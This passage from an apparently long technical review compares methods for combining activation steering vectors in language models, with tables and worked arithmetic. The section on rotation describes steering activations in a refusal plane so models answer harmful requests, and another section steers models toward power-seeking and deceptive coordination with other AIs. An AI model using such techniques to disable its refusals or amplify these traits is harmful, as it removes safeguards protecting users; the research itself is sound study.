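The answers were also only one token long. The prompt ended with an open bracket so that the model's next token would be A or B, or yes or no. This makes scoring easy, but it doesn't test whether the model can still write a coherent paragraph with five vectors active.

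### A newer comparison with free-form answers

In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with written responses. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B toward two groups of unwanted traits, targeting all the traits in a group at once. One group contained four traits, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and the other contained evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for each trait. They measured the slope of this score against the steering strength α, which they varied from -1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 0.2 means that raising α by 1 raises the score by 0.2 points.

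One study compared adding a single averaged vector at one layer with adding separate vectors, each at its own fixed layer. It tested both difference-in-means vectors and vectors trained by optimization. Using separate layers gave the higher slope in 11 of 14 comparisons for Llama but only 6 of 14 for Mistral.

Here too, averaging the vectors for four traits reduces each to a quarter of its strength, while splitting them across layers applies each in full. If the effects were proportional to strength, multiplying the averaged vector's slope by four would correct for this. The table shows the slopes with this correction for the difference-in-means vectors in Llama.

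| Trait | Averaged vector | Averaged vector × 4 | Layer splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.026 | 0.104 | 0.216 |
| Wealth-seeking | -0.001 | -0.004 | 0.039 |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| Deceptive coordination with other AIs | 0.026 | 0.104 | 0.074 |

Splitting leads on all four traits before the correction and on three after it. When the trained vectors are included, it leads in all eight Llama comparisons before the correction and in five after it. The correction is crude, because steering effects are rarely proportional to strength, but it suggests that much of splitting's apparent advantage comes from stronger vectors. Power-seeking is the clearest exception, because its slope under splitting is about eight times the averaged vector's slope before the correction and still twice that slope after it.

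The Mistral results show how much depends on choosing good layers. The researchers chose each vector's layer by steering at one layer at a time and measuring how well that separated responses with and without the trait. This procedure selected layer 2 for the trained hallucination vector. Splitting gave a slope of -0.462, so adding the vector made the model hallucinate less. The averaged vector, at layer 13, gave a slope of +0.515. Layer 2 may have been a poor choice, or the evil vector at layer 1 may have interfered with the hallucination vector at layer 2. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

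Several traits may also work best at the same layer. In Mistral, three of the four traits in the first group worked best at layer 0, but only one vector could be added there, so the procedure moved the other two to layers 1 and 2. In such cases, using separate layers loses some of the benefit of adding each vector where it works best.

The best layer for a vector may change during a response. Wicaksana and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and two trait vectors at every layer while the model wrote unsteered text. Relative to its usual level, the similarity peaked at different layers for the two traits, and the peaks moved as the response went on. Their method, SYNC, therefore chooses a layer for each vector at every generated token. It had the highest slope of the three methods in 21 of 28 comparisons.

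But SYNC also differs from fixed splitting by adding the averaged vector at every layer while the model reads the prompt. In separate tests of the two changes, this step accounted for most of the improvement, while changing layers during generation gave a statistically significant gain in slope in only one of the combinations tested. If merging were the main problem, a merged vector probably wouldn't help so much. Steering at many layers instead of one may matter more, as the happiness experiment in *Stories in Space* also suggests.

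### Two instructions in Phi-3

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, added vectors at different layers for instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing in lowercase. They extracted each vector by comparing activations at the end of a prompt with and without the instruction. They then looked for the layer where the vector helped most without damaging the text.

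"Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering" combined two instructions in Microsoft's small Phi-3 model by adding each vector at its own best layer. One experiment combined format instructions with a length limit, and another combined lowercase text with a ban on a particular word. In both experiments, the model followed each kind of instruction more often than it did without steering. The paper did not test merging the vectors, because van der Weij and colleagues had found merging largely unsuccessful. The results show that adding vectors at different layers can work for pairs of instructions, but not that it works better than adding them at the same layer.

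The way they set the steering strength may have contributed to the success. For format instructions, they chose a new strength c for each activation x:

c = z̄ − x · u

Here u is the unit steering vector and z̄ is the average projection onto u when the prompt contains the instruction. Adding cu brings the projection to z̄. For example, if z̄ is 5 and the activation's projection is 3, the strength c is 2. If an earlier steering vector has raised the projection to 4, c falls to 1, and if it has lowered the projection to 2, c rises to 3.

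The rule therefore corrects for overlap automatically, but only for the vector added later. If that vector counteracts a fixed-strength vector added at an earlier layer, the rule doesn't adjust the earlier one. One could apply the same rule within a single layer by adding the vectors one at a time and measuring the projection each time, so this advantage doesn't require adding them at different layers.

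Phi-3 may also be unusually well suited to adding vectors at different layers. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighboring layers in the Phi models do not systematically oppose each other, unlike those in Llama 3 or Mistral, so an early vector may be weakened less before it reaches the later layers. The paired instructions are also unlikely to conflict, since a lowercase text can avoid a given word as easily as any other text.

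### Language at an early layer, conciseness in the middle

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* makes the strongest claim for layer splitting. It argues that adding vectors works reliably when each one has the right layer and strength, and that earlier failures came from poor settings. The study tested two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and tried four layers and five strengths for each vector on its own.

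The best layer differed between the two vectors. Changing the output language worked best at the earliest of the four layers and hardly at all at the latest, while conciseness generally worked best at the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector was therefore added at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. In the largest model, they were added at layers 16 and 36, respectively.

The study then tested whether the models could answer English questions briefly in another language. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length and the relevance of the answers. One low score pulls a harmonic mean down more than an ordinary average, so a model that wrote excellent German at its usual length would do badly. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

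Steering with both vectors generally had a lower average score than a prompt asking for a brief answer in the target language. Results varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst of the four models, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did best. The two vectors were close to orthogonal, had equal length before scaling and were added at the layers chosen for them, so the setup avoided most of the problems a developer can calculate in advance. By contrast, combining the language vector with the study's refusal-suppressing vector beat prompting in all four models.

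The study attributes the result to the slight overlap in the late layers mentioned in the previous section. But it measured overlap between vectors from the same layer, while the vectors it combined came from different layers. Overlap between two late-layer vectors that were never added to the model cannot directly explain the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relevant number is the cosine similarity between the language vector from layer 6 and the conciseness vector from layer 14.

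If the pair does worse than a prompt, that doesn't prove interference either, because asking for a short answer may work better than steering toward one even when the vectors' effects add up perfectly. The study also used the strengths that worked best for each vector alone, and a different pair of strengths might have worked better together.

The study's main results also don't show that separate layers were necessary, because they include no test in which the language vector shares a layer with the conciseness vector. When the study combined all three vectors, the conciseness vector and the refusal-suppressing vector shared a layer in every model, and the combination still scored above prompting in all four models. One of the study's successes therefore relied partly on same-layer addition, although prompting was a fairly low bar because the prompted models often refused to answer.

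### What would a clean comparison hold fixed?

To find out whether splitting reduces interference, a researcher would have to separate the benefit of a better layer from the benefit of keeping the vectors apart. For language and conciseness in Llama-3.1-8B, this would take four combined runs:

| Layout | Language vector | Conciseness vector |
|---|---|---|
| Split | layer 6 | layer 14 |
| Both early | layer 6 | layer 6 |
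| Both in the middle | layer 14 | layer 14 |
| Reversed | layer 14 | layer 6 |

The researcher would also run each vector alone at both layers. The interference with the language vector is then

(its effect with both vectors active) − (its effect alone at the same layer)

and the same calculation applies to conciseness. Without the single-vector runs, a better layer can look like less interference. Suppose the language vector alone turns 90% of answers into German at layer 6 but only 50% at layer 14. With the conciseness vector added at layer 14, the figures fall to 70% and 45%. Splitting gives 25 points more German, but it also has more interference, a loss of 20 points compared with 5. (These numbers are invented.) A developer who only wants German answers would still choose splitting, but the reason would be that layer 6 is a better place for the language vector.

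The steering strengths also need care, since a fixed α has a different effect at each layer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) scales α by the average length of the residual stream at each layer, so that the push is always the same fraction of the activation. Tuning each vector alone until it has the same effect at both layers is probably better here, because interference is a change in that effect. Sometimes no strength will achieve this. For example, the language vectors barely worked at the latest layers at any strength the study tried.

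The comparison should also allow every layout the same number of attempts to find good steering strengths, and it should score free-form text for coherence. Measuring only the strength of the traits could be misleading, because Subbiah and colleagues found that placing vectors at different layers amplified the traits but produced less coherent text than using unit-length vectors at one layer.

The language and conciseness vectors are nearly orthogonal at most depths, so splitting them across layers has little overlap to reduce. All four layouts might give similar results for this pair even if splitting works well on vectors that conflict, so the test should include a conflicting pair, such as the concise and expert tones.

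## How many vectors can be combined before control or fluency is lost?

There is no fixed limit, but the losses start with the second vector. When a developer adds two vectors, each trait usually appears much more weakly than with its vector alone. With four vectors, most of the methods Subbiah and colleagues compared no longer produced the requested writing styles in summaries and emails.

### Scoring several traits at once

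Suppose a developer steers toward formality and brevity, and a judge gives the text 0.9 for formality and 0.1 for brevity. The ordinary average is 0.5, the same as for a text that scores 0.5 on both. The harmonic mean, which *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* used for its overall score, is much lower:

2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.18

According to *MAxBench* (2026), the steering benchmark AxBench also combines its scores for the target concept, fluency and instruction-following in this way.

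A model can get a high harmonic mean on traits it already shows without steering, so *ORBIT* measures the change in each trait, Δ, the steered score minus the unsteered score. For two traits, the magnitude of its geometric gain is √(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂|). The sign is positive if both traits improved and negative otherwise.

| Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 | Average change | Geometric gain |
|---|---|---|---|
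| +4 | +1 | +2.5 | +2 |
| +4 | -1 | +1.5 | -2 |
| -4 | -1 | -2.5 | -2 |

The measure is useful in cases like the second row, where the average change looks good even though one trait got worse. Its weakness, shown in the third row, is that a negative gain can mean either that one trait failed or that all of them did.

*ORBIT* also averages the gain over many combinations of traits, so a positive figure can include failures. When the paper tested its own rotation method on sets of three tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was +0.02, but the weakest tone in each set fell by an average of 0.99 points out of 10. The positive gains therefore don't justify the paper's conclusion that all the targeted traits improve together.

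The share of targeted traits that improve is a simpler measure, but *ORBIT* reports it as 57% in its text and 81% in its table for the same test. The change in the weakest trait is probably the most useful single number.

### What happens when coherence stays fixed

*ORBIT* tested same-layer addition on every combination of one, two or three tones from a set of five, and did the same with five personality traits. For each combination, the researchers searched for the largest steering strength that kept the text coherent. Coherence therefore stayed between 84 and 89 out of 100, and adding vectors reduced control instead. The table shows how much the average trait score, on a scale of 0 to 10, rose above the unsteered model's, averaged across three models.

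| Vectors added | Tones | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Combining two vectors leaves only about a third of the single-vector effect, and combining three leaves about a fifth. Even when the average effect is positive, individual tones can weaken. For three tones in the smaller Llama model, the average rose by 0.27 while the weakest tone fell by 0.99.

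Part of this drop comes from the limit on the total push. If the text stays fluent only up to a total push of length 1, then K orthogonal vectors of equal length can each have a length of at most 1/√K. Each trait then gets 71% of its original push with two vectors and 58% with three. The measured effects fell much further, so overlap between the vectors or nonlinearity probably matters too, or the traits may barely change until the push passes some threshold.

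The judge's scoring may also account for some of the drop. Each tone appears equally often at every number of vectors, so the unsteered average should stay the same. In the smaller Llama model, however, it rose from 3.80 with one tone to 5.06 with two and 5.22 with three. The judge probably scores a tone differently when it scores other tones at the same time, which could shrink the measured effect of steering.

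*ORBIT* also tested adding vectors for four and five tones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average scores were 4.64 and 4.58, with coherence around 87. The paper gives no unsteered scores for these combinations, but the unsteered average for three tones was 5.16. Adding four or five vectors may therefore have been no better than adding none.

### Combining 36 writing styles

Subbiah and colleagues worked with 36 writing traits, such as sarcasm, rhyme and the use of bullet points, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first tuned each trait alone, which gave it a strength α and a layer, either 16 or 20. They then compared four ways of combining the vectors. For two traits, with u₁ and u₂ as the vectors v₁ and v₂ scaled to length 1, the methods are:

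- Different layers: add α₁v₁ and α₂v₂, each at its own tuned layer.
- Orthogonalized: remove the part of v₂ that lies along v₁, which leaves v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁, then add α₁v₁ + α₂v₂′ at one layer.
- Tuned mean: add (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2 at one layer.
- Unit norm: add α(u₁ + u₂)/2 at one layer, with the same α for every pair.

For the unit-norm method, α was set to about twice the average length of the steering vectors at each layer. This came to 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 in Qwen, and 4 and 8 in Llama.

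They tested pairs of traits on short questions like those used to extract the vectors. Another language model scored each trait and the text's coherence from 0 to 100. The "change" column compares the average trait score with the score for the same traits when single vectors were used.

| Model | Method | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Average | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Orthogonalized | 45.2 | 48.3 | 46.8 | -28.5 | 36.8 |
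| Qwen | Different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | -26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen | Tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 45.4 | -29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 36.5 | -40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Unit norm, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 56.4 | -20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Orthogonalized | 63.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 | -15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama | Different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 53.0 | -18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama | Tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 52.3 | -19.9 | 65.0 |
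| Llama | Unit norm, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 | -25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama | Unit norm, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 49.2 | -22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression. Only the unit-norm methods reached an average coherence of 75, the minimum the researchers had required when tuning single vectors. The harmonic mean of expression and coherence is highest for unit norm at layer 20, at 65 in Qwen and 63 in Llama, compared with 45 and 50 for different layers. The average trait scores have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the smaller differences in expression could be noise, but the gaps in coherence are too large to be noise.

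The unit-norm methods, however, were less balanced. At layer 20 in Qwen, the first trait scored 13 points higher than the second. The formula treats both vectors the same way, so their order cannot explain the gap. Some traits probably need a larger α than others, but these methods use the same α for both vectors.

For larger combinations, Subbiah and colleagues switched to summaries and emails, and a judge scored each trait from -2 to 2. Trait expression fell with each added vector under every method. At four traits, most methods had an average score of zero or less. Only the unit-norm methods kept the text coherent. The best compromise was unit norm at layer 20 for Qwen and the tuned mean for Llama.

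These scores are ordinary averages, so a zero could mean that two traits succeeded fully and two failed completely. Many of the vectors also work less well on the writing tasks even when used alone, so scores on those tasks start lower.

Text generated with unit-norm vectors became more coherent as the number of traits grew, which follows from the formula. Each of the K vectors gets a push of α/K, and the total push has length α/√K if the vectors are orthogonal. Going from two traits to four halves the push for each trait and shortens the total by 29%, so weaker steering partly explains the poor trait expression at four. Doubling α would restore each trait's push but make the total 41% longer than with two traits. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising α as traits are added, but they did not test this.

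### Was layer placement to blame?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors applied at different layers amplify each other's effects until the text becomes incoherent, while vectors applied at the same layer can balance each other out. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer placement, because the different-layers method applies both vectors at full strength, while the same-layer method, a tuned mean, halves each one.

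The gap with unit norm is probably larger. For a pair, α/2 is about the average length of a steering vector, so each vector has roughly the effect of an average vector at strength 1. The researchers searched strengths from 1 to 5 when tuning each trait alone, so many of the tuned vectors were probably much stronger than their unit-norm versions.

The tuning procedure also made incoherence likely. It favored the strongest trait expression that kept coherence above the minimum, so a tuned vector may already be close to the point where the text becomes incoherent. Adding a second vector at full strength can easily push the text past that point.

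The orthogonalized method is a better comparison because it also uses full strengths, apart from the overlap it removes, but adds both vectors at one layer. Its coherence was 3.7 points lower than with different layers in Qwen and 8.3 points higher in Llama, so placement had no consistent effect. Halving the strengths raised coherence in both models. The tuned mean, which halves them, scored 11 points higher than the orthogonalized method in Qwen and 9 points higher in Llama.

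Even this comparison is imperfect because the methods overlap. When two traits had the same tuned layer, the different-layers method moved the second vector by only one layer and didn't retune its strength, which is very close to same-layer addition. When the tuned layers differed, the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods became the same as the different-layers method. If half of the pairs had different tuned layers, a true gap of 20 points between two of these methods would appear as 10.

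The averages may also cover different pairs. Working back from the changes in the table gives a single-vector score of 75.3 for the orthogonalized and tuned-mean rows in Qwen, but 76.5 for the different-layers row. These scores would be equal if every method had been tested on the same pairs.

### A rough upper limit

A simple calculation shows how the possible number of vectors depends on the traits. Suppose each trait needs a push of at least m to become visible, and the text stays coherent up to a total push of length B. If the vectors are orthogonal, K of them at strength m have a total length of m√K. This stays within the limit when

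K ≤ (B/m)²

Four vectors can be combined if the text stays fluent at twice the steering strength that a trait needs, and nine if it stays fluent at three times that strength. The readability vector that Braun and colleagues tested gave nearly its full effect at a strength of 0.5, and fluency dropped sharply only above 1, so four similar vectors might fit. Their toxicity vector had little effect until the text was already becoming incoherent, so at most one such vector would fit.

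This calculation assumes that only the total length damages the text and that the later layers don't create new interactions. Opposing vectors make the limit stricter.

### More traits to keep apart

A long list of traits can cause problems even when a developer steers toward only one of them. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for values such as accuracy and social justice in answers to questions about climate. They steered toward one value at a time and asked a judge whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized each value more. They defined the net steering effect as the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other values.

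With four values, ordinary steering of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model won 55.2% of comparisons on the target value and 49.4% on the others, for a net effect of 5.9 points after rounding. The net effect fell to -3.5 points with eight values and -3.4 with ten, meaning that the other values gained more than the target.

These results show that the vectors become less specific as the list of values grows. They don't show that eight or ten vectors interfere when added together, because ordinary steering toward one value adds only that value's vector. The paper's low score for layer splitting (1.5 points) is also weak evidence about combinations, because only one vector was active in each test.

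Pan and colleagues measure the overlap of a whole set of vectors with its condition number. To calculate it, consider every set of strengths whose squares sum to 1. The condition number is the squared length of the longest combined vector these strengths can produce, divided by the squared length of the shortest. It is 1 for orthogonal unit vectors. If every pair among K unit vectors has the same positive cosine similarity c, it equals

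(1 + (K − 1)c) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.8, this gives a condition number of 17 for four vectors and 49 for twelve. Pan and colleagues measured 24.4 for four and 329.7 for twelve, so the set of twelve probably includes some vectors that a mix of the others can nearly reproduce. When the condition number is high, some requests, such as more social justice but less emphasis on the future, require subtracting nearly identical vectors. Little is left after the subtraction, so the developer needs very large strengths.

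### Why tuning gets harder

Even a single vector can take a lot of tuning. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) allows 50 trials to choose one vector's layer and strength from all layers and nine strengths. It found that some concepts work with many settings, while others need a narrow range.

Each added vector multiplies the number of possible settings. The first stage of Subbiah and colleagues' search tried two layers and five strengths, or 10 settings per trait. Tuning four traits separately takes at most 40 trials at this stage, but testing every joint setting would take 10,000 (10⁴). At five questions per setting, that is 50,000 responses for one combination of traits.

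Tuning each vector separately takes much less computation than tuning them together, but the strengths that work best individually may not work in combination. If the vectors overlap, changing one vector's strength also affects the other traits. Even if they don't overlap, each vector adds to the total change in the model's activations, which can make the text less fluent. Adding a fifth trait can therefore require retuning the strengths of the other four.

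A developer choosing a layer has to consider coherence as well as trait scores. In one *ORBIT* test, adding humor and sycophancy vectors at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a trait score of 6.1, compared with 0.7 at layers 4 and 28. But coherence at layer 16 was 50, and much of the output was gibberish.

Bayesian optimization can reduce the number of trials by using earlier results to predict which strengths are worth trying next. *Steer2Adapt* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine five personality vectors for reasoning tasks, with strengths between -2 and 2. Each search takes 400 trials, whereas a full grid in steps of 0.5 would need 9⁵ = 59,049. On a coding benchmark, the combination raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 59.1 to 72.3.

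This is easier than expressing five traits at once, because the search maximizes a single task score and none of the traits has to be visible in the answer. A user who wants sarcasm, hyperbole and informality needs all three to appear, so a search would have to maximize something like the score of the weakest trait while also checking coherence.

### Traits that fail on their own

Better tuning won't help much if one of the vectors doesn't work alone. Subbiah and colleagues found that six traits ranked among the ten least effective in both models: tweet style, third-person perspective, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay style. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the ten most effective in both. The researchers suggest that steering works best for common styles that affect the whole text. Rhyme, for example, matters mostly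 at the ends of lines, but the vector affects every token.

The more traits a developer combines, the more likely the set is to include a weak one. If six of the 36 traits are weak, a random pair includes at least one of them 31% of the time, and a random set of four does so 53% of the time. A user's request can include more weak traits than a random set usually would. One imaginary user in the benchmark wants encyclopedia summaries that rhyme, use modern slang and read like a screenplay, and two of those three traits are weak.

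If rhyme doesn't improve, the geometric gain for this user cannot be positive, however well the slang vector works. Subbiah and colleagues' change scores help distinguish this failure from interference.

Correcting for overlap doesn't remove this limit. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, a social justice vector extracted with PCA had a net effect of -0.1 points before the correction and -5.1 points after it. They conclude that the correction cannot create a signal that the vector lacks.

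A trait that is weak in one setting can still be usable in another. Emoji use responded well to steering in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true for onomatopoeia. Tweet style was one of the six traits that were weak on short questions, but it became much stronger in both models when the task was to write summaries.

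## Can the vectors be changed so that they no longer conflict?

Besides choosing layers and strengths, a developer can change the steering vectors themselves or replace addition with an operation that depends on the current activation. Several such methods control combined traits better than plain addition. But some of their largest gains also appear with a single trait or with vectors that barely overlap. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from better-chosen strengths and from steering at more layers.

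### Removing the overlap

Orthogonalization, one of the methods in the writing-style comparison above, removes the part of one vector that lies along another. For unit vectors u₁ and u₂ with cosine similarity c, it keeps u₁ and replaces u₂ with u₂ − cu₁.

Suppose a concise vector is (1, 0) and an expert vector is (-0.6, 0.8), so that c = -0.6. The new expert vector is

(-0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

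It is at right angles to the concise vector, so adding it no longer makes the text less concise. But the concise vector still pushes against the original expert direction. The sum of the concise vector and the new expert vector is (1, 0.8), which gives these pushes:

concise: (1, 0.8) · (1, 0) = 1
expert: (1, 0.8) · (-0.6, 0.8) = 0.04

With plain addition, both traits would get a push of 0.4. Orthogonalization gives the first trait its full push and the second almost nothing. Reversing the order swaps the two pushes, so the developer has to decide which trait matters more. For the measured similarity of -0.45 between concise and expert tones, orthogonalization gives pushes of 1 and 0.35, while plain addition gives 0.55 each.

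Orthogonalization works better on vectors that point in similar directions, which can steer the model too much when added together. At a cosine similarity of 0.46, the pushes along the two original directions are 1 and 1.25 instead of 1.46 each. But the shared part that orthogonalization removes from one vector may carry some of the wanted behavior. If warm and empathetic tones both rely on kind wording, that vector loses some of its push toward kind wording.

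Orthogonalizing also shortens the second vector to √(1 − c²) of its original length, where c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The power and coordination vectors in Llama 2 Chat have a similarity of 0.87, so slightly less than half of the length remains. A developer can scale the vector back up, but this also roughly doubles any noise in it. In tests by Subbiah and colleagues, orthogonalized pairs did not do clearly better than the other methods.

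### Setting a trait to a chosen level

Ogasawara and colleagues combine a form of orthogonalization with two changes to the steering strength. For the first change, called clipping, they measure each vector's trait at many strengths and look for an interval around zero in which the trait rises steadily from near its lowest level to near its highest. They then relabel the ends of the interval as -1 and 1. The interval for the power trait runs from about -0.6 to 0.5, so a clipped strength of 1 means adding half the original vector.

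Their other change is to set the trait to a target level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Stolfo and colleagues did this for format instructions, but their target was always the average projection of examples with the trait. Here the developer can choose the target. If p₊ and p₋ are the average projections of the examples with and without the trait, a strength of α moves the activation's projection to

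t = ((1 + α)/2) p₊ + ((1 − α)/2) p₋

Suppose p₊ = 5 and p₋ = 1. At α = 0.5, the target is 4. An activation with a projection of 2 moves up by 2, while one with a projection of 6 moves down by 2.

The table shows how these changes affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that test truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer.

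| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Plain addition | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Addition with clipping | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting the level | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Setting the level, orthogonalized | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

Clipping undoes much of the damage from plain addition, but only setting the level beats no steering. Orthogonalization slightly lowers all three scores.

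### Separate coordinates for each trait

Setting levels creates a new problem when vectors overlap. If a developer sets warmth and then sycophancy, the second step also changes the warmth projection. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by describing each activation in terms of the steering vectors. Suppose u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2.2, 1.6). This activation equals

1 × u₁ + 2 × u₂

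so its coordinates are 1 and 2. To set the first coordinate to 3, the method adds 2u₁, which gives (4.2, 1.6), or 3u₁ + 2u₂. The second coordinate is still 2, so the order of the steps no longer matters. With more traits or dimensions, the method solves the same kind of equation and leaves everything outside the space spanned by the steering vectors unchanged.

However, the vectors still overlap inside the model. In the example, the activation's projection onto u₂ rises from 2.6 to 3.8, although its second coordinate stays the same. If a later layer responds to that projection, it will react as if the second trait had increased. The new coordinates also make a difference only when the developer sets a coordinate to a target. In ordinary addition, raising the first coordinate by α adds αu₁ to the activation, the same vector as before.

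Ogasawara and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 Chat with five pairs of traits whose vectors have correlations between 0.62 and 0.87. They scored each trait by how much the model favored the answer that matched it. Sensitivity is how much one trait's score varies as the other trait's strength changes, so lower is better. Range is how far the first trait's score can move, so higher is better.

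| Method | Sensitivity | Range with other trait at -1 | Range with other trait at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting levels | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting levels in separate coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement in range comes from setting levels. Using separate coordinates adds nothing to the range in one case and 0.47 in the other, but it makes the result independent of the order in which the vectors are applied. The vectors for myopia and wealth-seeking are nearly orthogonal, and for this pair plain addition gave a larger range for myopia than either of the other methods.

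The results were different for written answers, which another language model scored from 0 to 10. Setting levels without separate coordinates gave an average range below 0.2. With separate coordinates, the range was 2.24 or 3.29, depending on the other trait's level, compared with 1.95 and 2.79 for plain addition. So the coordinates seem necessary for written answers, but the complete method is only slightly better than adding the vectors.

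The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model were mixed. The complete method had a wider average range than plain addition with the other trait at -1 (0.69 compared with 0.54), but a narrower one with the other trait at 1 (0.38 compared with 0.62). Ogasawara and colleagues conclude that their methods mostly carry over to newer models, which seems optimistic.

### When the examples mix the traits

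These corrections did not fully resolve the conflict when Llama 2 Chat was steered to be warmer and less sycophantic. Plain addition had halved the warmth score, from 61.5 without steering to 30.0. The complete method reached 43.0 at the same level of sycophancy, still well below the unsteered score.

Ogasawara and colleagues also report a warmth score of 42.0 for addition in the new coordinates. By their formulas, this method should give the same result as plain addition. The gap between the two scores probably comes from some other difference between the runs, perhaps in how the strengths were scaled.

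They attribute the remaining problem partly to the examples. Some examples meant to show only one trait seem to contain both, and almost no activations lie in the region corresponding to warmth without sycophancy. Orthogonalization can remove the linear overlap between two vectors, but it can't make up for a lack of warm, honest answers in the data.

Collecting cleaner examples may not be enough, because the researchers had already tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. They generated 1,000 sets of five answers, ranging from very cold to very warm, that kept the advice and the degree of agreement the same within each set. An automated review of 503 sets in which the answers were supposed to contradict the user's belief found none that endorsed it, at any level of warmth. The mixing may therefore come from the sycophancy examples, which are from an older dataset, or from how the model represents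 the two traits.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length, while rotating the activation changes only its direction. Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Angular Steering* that direction is what matters, because most current models rescale activations before each layer's computations.

Their method rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the difference-in-means vector that is most similar to those from other layers. The other, b₂, captures how this vector varies from layer to layer. If p is the part of the activation h that lies in the plane, rotating it to an angle θ gives

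h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For example, if p is (3, 4), its length is 5. Rotating it to 0 degrees gives (5, 0), and rotating it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5). The rest of the activation stays the same.

Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane associated with refusal, going through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees. The six models they tested, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, went from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back to refusing, although the effect was weak in one Gemma model. When they rotated every activation, the two smallest models wrote incoherent text over much of the circle. Rotating only the activations that pointed toward refusal largely solved this.

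This method handles one trait. Rotating toward a second trait afterward can undo the first rotation, so rotation alone doesn't remove conflicts.

### ORBIT, step by step

*ORBIT* extends rotation to several traits. It intervenes twice in each transformer block, at every layer, and changes only the newest token of the response. The procedure has six steps:

1. For each trait k, build a plane. The first axis is the difference-in-means vector, and the second is the main direction in which the individual differences vary around that mean. Let uₖ be the first axis scaled to length 1.
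2. Merge the planes into one joint subspace. With K traits, it has at most 2K dimensions.
3. Compute a gate for each trait, gₖ = max(0, −h · uₖ). The gate is zero if the activation already points toward the trait, and it increases the further the activation points away.
4. Add the trait vectors with their gates as weights, r = Σₖ gₖuₖ, and scale the result to length 1. This is the target direction.
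5. Take the part of the activation inside the joint subspace and turn it to the target direction without changing its length. Leave the rest alone.
6. Optionally, add a boost in the direction of each trait whose gate is open.

Take the concise and expert vectors from before, (1, 0) and (-0.6, 0.8), and give them a third coordinate of 0. Ignore the second axis of each plane, so that the joint subspace is just the first two coordinates. Let the token's activation be (-1, -2, 3). Its projections are

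concise: -1
expert: (-1)(-0.6) + (-2)(0.8) = -1

The activation points away from both traits equally, so both gates are 1. The weighted sum is (1, 0) + (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 0.8), which becomes (0.447, 0.894) when scaled to length 1. The part of the activation inside the subspace, (-1, -2), has length √5 ≈ 2.236. Rotating it to the target direction gives (1, 2), so the new activation is (1, 2, 3). Both projections are now 1.

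Adding the two vectors at a strength of 5 would have produced the same activation, since (-1, -2) + 5 × (0.4, 0.8) = (1, 2). For this token, the rotation automatically applied a large enough strength and kept the activation's length the same, but it didn't remove the conflict between the vectors.

The two traits end up less balanced when the activation opposes one more strongly than the other. For an activation of (-3, -4, 3), the projections are -3 for concise and -1.4 for expert. After rotation, they are 4.4 and -0.8. The expert projection has improved but is still negative, though the next layers may correct it.

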